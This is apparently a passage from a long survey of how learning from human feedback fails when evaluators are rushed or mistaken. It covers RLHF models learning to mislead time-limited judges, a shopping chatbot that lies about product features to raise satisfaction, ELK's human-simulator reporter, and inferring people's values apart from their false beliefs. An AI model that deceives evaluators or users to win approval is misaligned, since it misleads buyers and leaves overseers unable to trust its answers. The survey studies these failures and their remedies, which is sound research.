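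A model in this position can only learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena-style rewards, but restored the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall. The missing text therefore explains why the original models couldn't improve. But accuracy had fallen slightly when Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, and that fall must depend partly on something else. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so it's unknown whether people would find their models' wrong answers more convincing.

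The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model trained on verdicts on arguments because real people can't check a long article in a limited time. But a person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation. This reward model couldn't check any, so it represented someone who never opens the passage.

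The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead, and question only how much this experiment shows about ordinary training.

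The study also had no group of human evaluators with more time, so its results don't show which mistakes the time limit caused and which the same people would have made anyway. The evaluators judged only whether answers were correct, and more detailed feedback might have been harder to exploit.

### Newer models and expert evaluators

More recent studies have tested people's judgement of stronger models, though without training a model on the verdicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a single answer, which was wrong in half the cases, and people could question the model. Their accuracy was 51.25% before the conversation and 48.75% after, a difference too small to be meaningful.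 On average, then, talking to a persuasive and knowledgeable adviser did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their mistakes in an earlier experiment of this type because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Noticing an error also did little to change their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so a learner trained on the revised ratings would receive much less information than the experts had.

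Experts can also lack the time or willingness to read everything they need to. *QEDBENCH* (2026) collected comments from specialists who graded AI-written proofs in university-level mathematics. On one research-level problem, a grader gave half marks to Gemini 3.0 Pro for a summary that "looks plausible at large", while saying that it shouldn't count as a proof. Another grader gave o3-deep-research a quarter of the marks on the same problem, but admitted to not having fully read the paper that the answer relied on. Although neither grader was fooled, a model trained on these marks would still be partly rewarded for a plausible summary of a proof it hadn't given.

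### Waiting for the consequences

One way to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one is to ask the person to label the answer later, when they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses.

In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of three products and their features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. The utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the feature and 0 if they buy nothing. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one gives 1.

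Suppose no television has 8K, but the chatbot says one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. Right after the conversation, the purchase looks worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest chatbot would have said nothing suitable was available, which has a utility of 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie. After delivery, the customer knows the purchase was worth −1, so feedback given then favours the honest answer.

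Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, and in other settings it could be harmful. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what the customer does and what happens next. They show the evaluator the result before asking for feedback. In immediate feedback, the expected value depends on the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can influence. Hindsight feedback replaces those beliefs with the simulator's model of the world, which the chatbot's claims don't affect. Mistakes in the simulator still produce wrong feedback, but the chatbot can't get better feedback by causing them.

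Liang and colleagues trained two chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons per task, using Llama-3.1-70B as both evaluator and simulator. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, dropping below zero in the shopping task. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The team then had 200 people each try one of two trained shopping chatbots. Each person rated the service out of five before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return it.

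| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, and collecting more of these ratings would not have shown which chatbot was misleading them. Once they knew the outcome, their ratings of the two differed by more than a point. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) further tested the models trained with immediate feedback and reports a systematic shift towards indifference to the truth. Because it tested the same models, it adds detail about the failure but does not independently replicate it.

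Hindsight works well here partly because the outcome is easy to find out. The simulator only needs information about whether the television has 8K. The equivalent for a program would be to run it on many realistic inputs. The consequences of a security vulnerability may not appear for years, and a simulator that doesn't detect the vulnerability won't show them.

In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so that rating couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable. Training only on second ratings would therefore teach a learner about the harm of false promises but not the harm of false discouragement. Liang and colleagues also tested a version of the training in which the evaluator receives all the information about the options, which closes this gap when that information is available.

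### Help with checking

Developers can also give evaluators tools that let them check more in the same time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code. But the AI critics sometimes invent flaws, so evaluators have to check the critiques too.

The kind of help evaluators get makes a large difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI system had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this work. The analysis focused on 280 sentences where the system was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time.

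People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unassisted people when the system's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict made people agree with the system whether or not it was right, whereas people could judge the quotations for themselves. The quotations were also copied word for word from real web pages, unlike many in the QuALITY arguments.

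Quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the same pool of people had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing the system's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

A model's help can make people more accurate without clearly helping them catch its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure, along with the two answers it rated most likely and a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. Labels collected this way would be more accurate on average, but most would still be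 wrong where the model is wrong, which is where a learner most needs correct labels.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people only about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY questions, although the comparison covers only a small number of the hardest ones. The method had no effect on tasks that required people to detect deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive.

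A second AI system that argues for the opposite answer can also help evaluators. In the study by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued against each other, and people's accuracy rose from 41.3%, but only to 57.6%. Bringing up sentences that the first debater left out can help the second debater's case. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a simpler version with one argument for each side neither helped nor hurt. When weaker AI models replaced people as judges, debate gave mixed results and sometimes reduced accuracy.

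If some evaluators check more carefully than others, the learner can also use that difference. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labeled the training feedback with how strict the evaluator was, then asked the trained model to respond as if to a strict one. The model's rate of false approvals fell from 47.9% to 21.6%, and shuffling the labels removed the benefit. These figures are averages, and three of the nine training runs failed to learn the distinction. The method also assumes that someone can say how strict each evaluator was, which is another fact about evaluators that their verdicts don't contain.

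### Asking the model what it knows

If the model has information about whether its answer is right, developers could try to get it to report that information. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why using human labels to train a model to do this might fail. Their example is an AI system that operates a vault containing a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. People approve the forecasts in which the diamond appears safe.

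Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent these changes somewhere in its calculations. Developers could therefore add a reporter, another part of the network that uses these calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases that people can check with confidence, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't check.

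Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's information into an answer that people can understand. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens to the diamond | What people would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
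|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | There | There | There |
| A thief carries it past the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | There | Gone | There |

If the developers use only cases that people can check, they leave out the last row, and both reporters agree with every label, however many there are. Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the video it forecasts. The translator computes T(z), the true answer, and the simulator computes H(v(z)), the answer a person would give after seeing the video. A case is checkable when the person gets it right, so T(z) = H(v(z)) in every such case, and these cases cannot distinguish the two reporters.

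Adding the last row with the label people would give makes the problem worse, because only the simulator matches that label. Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. If people answer 10,000 questions and get 1% wrong in predictable ways, a perfect simulator matches every label, while the translator disagrees with 100. Training would then favour the simulator, and more data would strengthen that preference.

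Better labels help up to a point. One proposal is to have a person plan a trick and then label the result. The planner knows what happened even when observers would not, so a reporter that imitates the observers gets these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human could devise, would get them right. Developers could also use AI assistants to improve people's understanding before they label anything. This rules out more simulators, but not one that imitates people with the same assistance. That reporter would fail only when the system found a trick that even these people couldn't understand.

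Another approach is to reward the reporter for something besides matching the labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator ignores everything that doesn't appear in the video. The Center gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would vary with the internal state but would be no more truthful.

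These are arguments about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or a truthful reporter. A truthful reporter may be simpler for a network to learn, but the labels alone don't guarantee that training will produce one, so developers need some other reason to expect it.

In the QuALITY task, a reporter trained on the verdicts of hurried readers could learn either whether the passage supports an answer or whether a hurried reader would think so. Developers can distinguish the two by paying some readers to take as long as they need. When the task is to judge programs, they can run more tests instead. These checks don't show whether the reporter has learned what is true or what a careful reader would conclude, but that difference matters only where careful readers are also wrong.

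Eliciting a model's knowledge also requires that the model have that knowledge. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier meant to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activations. An earlier version of the method had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. The new probe did little better than guessing on models that had learned to win approval. It may have missed information that was there, but a model that never learned to tell good programs from bad ones may also contain no record of the faults in what it writes. In the reading task, the software had usually cut the relevant part of the passage before the model could learn from it.

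## Evaluators who misjudge how a machine moves

An evaluator with all the time she needs can still misjudge a clip, because clips often end before the consequences of the actions they show, and she has to imagine the rest. She does this using her beliefs about the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the world. If a clip ends with a cart driving towards a wall, for example, whether she imagines a crash depends on how quickly she thinks the cart can stop.

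### Two people and a cart

Ana and Ben compare two clips of a delivery cart approaching a wall. The cart drives fast in one clip and slowly in the other, and both clips end just before it brakes. Ana and Ben both give speed a value of 1 and hitting the wall a value of −4. The cart always stops in time, and Ana knows this. Ben thinks that its brakes are weak and that it has a 75% chance of hitting the wall when it drives fast. He expects it to stop when it drives slowly.

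For Ana, the fast clip is worth 1 more than the slow one, so she picks it 73% of the time (with β = 1). For Ben, the difference is 1 − 0.75 × 4 = −2, so he picks the fast clip 12% of the time.

Now suppose the learner has a correct model of the brakes and assumes that Ana and Ben do too. Neither clip leads to a collision, so the learner attributes the whole difference to speed. It infers that speed is worth 1 to Ana and −2 to Ben. It will then drive Ben's cart slowly even across an empty yard, where he would like it to go fast.

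Let v be the value of speed, c the cost of a collision and p the probability of a collision after the fast clip, as the evaluator sees it. Ben's choices determine only that v − pc = −2. Someone who dislikes speed and trusts the brakes, with v = −2 and p = 0, would make the same choices. Call him Carl. The table shows how often each person picks the fast cart in three comparisons:

| What the two clips show | Ana | Ben | Carl |
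|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow approach to the wall, ending before the cart brakes | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| The same approaches, continuing until the cart has stopped | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Fast and slow driving in an empty yard | 73% | 73% | 12% |

Either of the last two comparisons shows that speed is worth 1 to Ben. To find c, the learner can show him a cart that hits the wall and one that stops, both at the same speed. In 98% of cases he picks the one that stops, so c = 4. The original clips then give p = 0.75, and the learner has recovered Ben's mistaken belief as well as his values.

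The longer clips work only if Ben judges the outcome he sees. If he thinks the cart was lucky and marks it down for taking a risk, his answer still depends on his belief about the brakes. This problem doesn't arise in the yard because there is no wall to hit.

The learner could also ask Ben about the brakes directly, by showing him two endings to the fast clip and asking which is more realistic. *RENEW* (2026) uses such judgements to correct a machine's model of its surroundings, but warns against confusing them with judgements of value. Someone who wants a robot to reach its goal quickly may prefer a clip of it passing through a wall, even though they know walls are solid.

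Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a general way to separate what people want from what they expect. They assume that a person scores an unfinished clip by

rewards during the clip + V(last state),

where V is the total reward the person expects afterwards, rightly or wrongly. The learner fits the rewards and V together, without assuming that V is accurate. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out and only the rewards affect the choice. In the longer cart clips, for example, the cart ends up at rest in the same place whether it came fast or slowly.

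In the paper's example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers clips in which it heads left. A learner that assumes she knows the layout infers a large reward at the left edge. The proposed model represents her mistake in V instead of in the reward.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that any rewards and V that fit all of a person's preferences between unfinished clips also rank complete futures correctly. The proof assumes that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually, which excludes someone who thinks a collision would wreck the cart permanently. It also requires preferences between clips of every length and with every ending. Ben's original clips alone would leave v undetermined in this model too.

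There is some evidence that evaluators do look ahead in this way. Marklund and Van Roy note that in the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, the learned reward functions reflected rewards people anticipated as well as what the clips showed.

### An experiment with slippery ground

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether changing people's beliefs about the dynamics changes their feedback when the goal stays the same. The 211 participants, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, helped a cartoon elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. They never saw Elfie follow a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

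Half the participants saw maps with dry grass and half saw ice and snow. They rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge of the holes, and drew some routes of their own. Then they received new information, chosen at random. One text described stable ground on which the edges were completely safe. The other described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the holes. Both texts described the ground without recommending a route, to discourage people from simply doing as they were told. Participants then rated the danger again and gave three types of feedback, in random order:

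- In pairwise preferences, they picked the better of two routes.
- In trajectory corrections, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In off-switch interventions, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie and made her replan from there.

For every map, Shaheen and colleagues calculated the best route on stable ground and on slippery ground. Each step lost 1 point, reaching the cookie earned 10 and a fall lost 100. On slippery ground, stepping on a tile beside a hole brought a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole, an expected loss of about 33 points, so a long detour was worthwhile. They scored feedback by how much closer it came to the slippery-ground routes than to the stable-ground ones.

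They then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some measured intermediate step and a part that doesn't. Here the treatment was the text, and the intermediate step was the participant's rating of the danger. The table compares people who read the danger text with people who read the safe one, in standard deviations:

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
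| Increase in perceived danger due to the text | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Increase in cautious feedback per unit of perceived danger | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the text on feedback through perceived danger | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Remaining effect of the text on feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The third row is the product of the first two. Its 95% intervals run from 0.29 to 0.92 for grass and from 0.15 to 0.55 for ice. Perceived danger accounts for a little over half of the total effect on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the rest may come from people who followed what they took to be a hint, and some from beliefs that a single five-point rating didn't capture.

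Shaheen and colleagues randomly assigned the texts people read, so the experiment gives strong evidence that the texts changed the feedback. The evidence that the texts did this by changing perceived danger is weaker, because the researchers didn't assign danger ratings at random. A cautious person may give higher ratings and also choose safer routes for other reasons. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for each person's earlier rating and routes.

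The study found no significant difference between the three types of feedback. This doesn't prove the effects are equal, but it gives no reason to expect that replacing comparisons with corrections would solve the problem. If people chose detours to avoid ground they wrongly thought was unstable, a learner that assumed they knew the ground was stable could conclude that they prefer longer routes.

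The two texts were blunt and contradicted each other, while real misconceptions are often subtler. Participants also couldn't discover a mistake by watching Elfie. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always be enough, since a cautious person may stop a machine before seeing that a manoeuvre is safe. Ben, for example, would never find out about the brakes if he stopped every fast cart early. The researchers didn't train a learner on the feedback, so the experiment doesn't measure how wrong the inferred values would have been.

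### Inferring the mistake from tasks with known goals

If a person's goal is already known, the learner can infer their beliefs from their actions. Suppose an engineer asks Ben to drive the cart and stop it on a painted line. He brakes four metres before the line, and the cart stops after one metre. If he wants to stop on the line, he must expect a stopping distance of about four metres. Economists have similarly inferred tennis players' beliefs from where the players serve.

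Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that people choose actions in the Boltzmann way, so the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = average of [reward + γ × value of the next state],

and the average runs over the next states that the person expects. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real dynamics in this average and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues instead use tasks with known rewards and solve for the dynamics the person has in mind. Their algorithm fits a separate Q for each task and one model of the person's beliefs for all of them. It looks for a combination that makes the observed actions probable, with a penalty wherever Q and the beliefs don't satisfy the equation.

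A single task isn't enough, because if Ben only ever drives to one line, the learner can explain any action by supposing that he expects it to take him straight there. Having him drive to lines in several places rules this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain how he drives to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that any effect a person expects from an action is the real effect of some available action. Under this assumption, the person may mix up the controls but doesn't expect an effect that none of them has.

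Once the learner has estimated a person's beliefs, it can hold them fixed and infer the person's goals in new tasks. Some ambiguity may remain, as with the flat-hunter. Even with Ben's p correctly estimated at 0.75, v = −2 and c = 0 fit the original clips as well as his real values do, so the learner still needs the clips from the yard.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users. In a seven-by-seven grid, each user was mistaken about which button moved them in which direction. The algorithm's estimate of this mistake improved as it saw more tasks, and it did better when the mistake was the same everywhere than when it varied across the grid. In another simulation, the user had to steer an object to a target with keys that set its acceleration. The user believed that the keys set its speed and that the object had no inertia, and so swung back and forth around the target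 or missed it. After 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks, the algorithm recovered both mistaken beliefs.

They also tested whether the estimated beliefs helped a learner infer rewards. In the grid, a standard method learned the right rewards when it used the estimated beliefs, but failed when it assumed the user knew the controls. An alternative that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than the standard method with the estimated beliefs. That fits the general finding that behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from their errors.

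The experiment with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. After a short practice, twelve people played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The nine possible landing sites served as tasks with known goals. To estimate the players' beliefs, the algorithm searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for those that best explained the players' actions. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which also meant weaker forces, and they often crashed into the ground.

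The assistant used this estimate without needing to know where the player wanted to land. Each time the player pressed a button, the assistant calculated where the spacecraft would go next in the slower game and chose the action that would bring the real spacecraft as close as possible to that position. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often. Their average rating for "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

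This doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs about the physics. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as if it ran at a lower speed. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. An assistant can correct the resulting actions either way. The difference matters more if the learner reuses the estimate to interpret judgements of clips, since slow reactions wouldn't affect someone who can watch a clip twice. The experiment with people tested only assistance, so the evidence that the method helps recover values comes from simulated users.

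The method assumes the person's beliefs stay the same while the learner studies them, but Ben would probably stop braking so early after a few attempts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that this and several related methods treat the person's way of acting as fixed.

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) try to infer a person's values and beliefs together from ratings of a robot's behaviour, without knowing the person's goals beforehand. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors, and an owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for doing the right thing. Their tests included a user study where a robot's appearance misled people about its abilities. Across the tests, the method recovered people's preferences better than methods that assumed correct beliefs, which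 sometimes inferred the opposite of what people wanted.

Their learner starts with probability distributions over possible values and beliefs, and assumes a specific formula for how people turn them into ratings. These assumptions help most where the feedback is least informative. With only the original cart clips, such a learner would have to rely on the assumptions to decide whether Ben dislikes speed or distrusts the brakes. Reddy and colleagues say their own algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that leaving the rewards unknown usually made it too hard to learn the right beliefs.

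### Whether to allow for the trained machine's mistakes

Ben is wrong about the cart in the clips, but the trained cart may drive worse than the one in the clips. An evaluator's feedback changes how a machine behaves, and the machine may fail to reproduce the behavior she approved. Dandekar and colleagues ask whether evaluators should take this into account.

They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. An evaluator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car learns to take that road but sometimes swerves, it will go over the edge. In the cart example, approaching the wall fast is better than approaching slowly only if 1 − 4p > 0, where p is the chance that the cart hits the wall. Ana's preference for the fast clip is therefore good guidance only if the trained cart will hit the wall less than one time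 in four.

Dandekar and colleagues model the evaluator as judging each action by how much better or worse it is than what she expects the trained machine to do on average in the same situation. They define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best trained policy, given the clips she compares. With unlimited error-free comparisons and a machine that can learn any behaviour, she should assume the machine will behave perfectly. Real machines have limits, so it may be better to assume imperfect behaviour. If she misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 lowers the return by at most 10. The proof assumes single-step clips, error-free comparisons and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state.

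They tested the idea on a simulated machine crossing a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliffs. The machine took a random action some fixed share of the time, however well it was trained, and a simulated evaluator made her choices on the basis of some assumed share. These are the average returns after training:

| Evaluator assumes | Really 0% random | Really 10% | Really 30% | Really 50% |
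|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, but assuming a perfect machine was at most 1.09 worse than the best alternative. When the machine was perfect, assuming that it would make mistakes made the result worse by between 4.43 and 6.21. In this grid, at least, an evaluator who didn't know how good the machine would be should have assumed that it was perfect.

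Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about a machine's abilities affect real people's choices. One group watched a self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious drive along the same route, both legal. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, each group had 46 people.

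People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

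The crash video may also have reminded people that driving is dangerous in general. To check whether it had changed their beliefs about this car, the researchers asked them which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate how safe each answer made the car sound. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out a more general fear of accidents.

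They recommend telling evaluators about a machine's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. The examples should be representative, because a developer who showed only successes could steer evaluators towards riskier choices.

This advice makes the most sense when developers train a policy directly on the comparisons, as Dandekar and colleagues did in the grid. The evaluators' allowance for the machine's mistakes becomes part of the policy, and the comparisons may become outdated when the machine improves. A car that has learned to drive well might still take the long road because evaluators once doubted its steering. If a learner can instead recover separate values for speed and collisions, as in Marklund and Van Roy's approach, engineers can update the estimate of the car's abilities without asking people to judge the clips again.

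## A person who walks to a closed café

Mira leaves her office for lunch and walks past an open noodle bar to a closed café. Whether this shows that she prefers the café depends on whether she thought it was open. The learner could separate Ben's values from his mistake about the brakes by showing him other clips, but a learner that watches people go about their day can use only what they happen to do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers people's preferences and beliefs together from short walks like Mira's.

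### What one walk shows

Suppose a meal at the noodle bar is worth 2 to Mira and arriving at a closed café is worth 0, and the learner is given both values. A meal at the café is worth 4 if she prefers it and 0 if she doesn't. The learner initially assigns a 50% probability to each case and, whatever her tastes, a 50% probability to her thinking the café is open. At the door of the noodle bar, she makes a Boltzmann-rational choice (with β = 1) between going in and walking on.

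If she prefers the café and thinks it is open, walking on looks 2 units better than going in, so she does it 88% of the time. In every other case it looks 2 units worse, so she does it 12% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of walking on, then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| Prefers the café | Thinks it is open | Probability before the walk | Chance of walking on | Probability after the walk |
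|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 88% | 71.1% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 12% | 9.6% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 12% | 9.6% |
| No | No | 25% | 12% | 9.6% |

The learner now assigns an 81% probability to her preferring the café and 81% to her not knowing it was closed. One explanation doesn't replace the other, because neither makes the walk likely on its own.

The result depends on what the learner assumed about her beliefs:

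| Assumed probability that she thinks the café is open | Probability that she prefers it, after the walk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 0% | 50% |

A learner that is certain she knew the café was closed gets no information about her taste in cafés, even from a thousand such walks. If it can also revise its estimate of the noodle bar, it will draw a false conclusion. If she walks past the noodle bar 88% of the time, for example, the learner will infer that a meal there is worth −2 to her and that she would rather go hungry.

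### Temptation as another explanation

Evans and colleagues model people who can be tempted as well as ignorant. Each person makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on beliefs, such as the chance that a shop is open, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The person may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

This kind of discounting can make people change their minds on the way. Suppose k = 1, doughnuts are worth 6 and a vegetarian meal is worth 9. Someone starts four steps from the doughnut shop and six from the vegetarian café. The doughnuts count as 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal as 9/7 ≈ 1.29, so she sets off for the café. But her route passes the doughnut shop, and at its door the doughnuts count as 6 and the meal, now two steps away, as 9/3 = 3, so she goes in.

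Evans and colleagues call a person naive if they don't foresee this change, and sophisticated if they do. A sophisticated person may take a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts. But if the longer route passes a closed noodle shop, the person may instead have been heading to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

The learner starts with a range of possible values, beliefs, discount rates and levels of randomness, all equally likely. It gives more weight to the combinations that best predict the observed walk. If it infers that the person believed the noodle shop was open, the detour suggests that they like noodles. The detour gives no information about how much they like noodles if the learner infers that they knew the shop was closed, just as Mira's walk gave none about the café.

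Evans and colleagues compared the learner's conclusions with those of people who saw the same maps. In one experiment, 120 people rated four explanations of a walk. They knew the walker had accurate information and had twice shown a preference for the vegetarian café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest.

In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. One suggested that the walker had found the noodle shop closed and "ended up settling for vegetarian cafe". For both walks, the top three explanations were the same for people and the learner. False beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than temptation, which requires the values to lie in a narrow range.

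In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and take the long route to the vegetarian café once. The learner put the probability that the walker preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of people thought the walker did. A learner without hyperbolic discounting would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. But the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 47% to 61%, so people may have been evenly split.

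These experiments test whether the learner reasons like a human onlooker. They can't show whether its conclusions are correct, because the walkers were figures on a map with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

### One policy and three sets of values

Evans and colleagues' learner allows for only a few kinds of human error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer if people might err in any way.

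They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward to a policy, so it includes all the person's reasoning, false beliefs and biases. A planner and a reward fit a policy π if p(R) = π. The learner observes π and has to work out both p and R.

Mira's policy is to walk on when she reaches the noodle bar. Here are three pairs that fit it:

| Description of Mira | Reward for walking on | Reward for going in | How the planner picks an action |
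|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Opposite values, always errs | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| No values | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of actions and ignores the reward |

The same construction works for everything else she does. In each situation, the rational version gets a reward of 1 for the action her policy specifies and 0 for any other. The version with opposite values gets −1 for that action and 0 for any other.

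An assistant that believed Mira was rational would try to help her by sending her to the closed café again. If it believed she had the opposite values, it would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does. If it believed she had no values, it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Any other reward fits too, because a planner that ignores its reward gives the same policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. Suppose the assistant has to choose between two restaurants for Mira, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. It may lose 2 if it always picks the same one, but if it tosses a coin it loses 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

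### Why more environments do not settle it

Amin and Singh could learn more about a demonstrator's values by rearranging the maze, but they assumed that the demonstrator always took the best route. Without that assumption, a new maze doesn't help, because someone who always picks the action with the lowest expected return under −R makes the same choices in every maze as someone who always picks the action with the highest expected return under R.

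Armstrong and Mindermann therefore give the learner the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. For Mira, this includes what she would do if she saw a sign saying the café was closed, or if someone hypnotised her. The learner can then predict everything she does, so watching her would give it no new information. Even so, all three descriptions in the table still fit her behaviour.

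### Why simplicity does not settle it either

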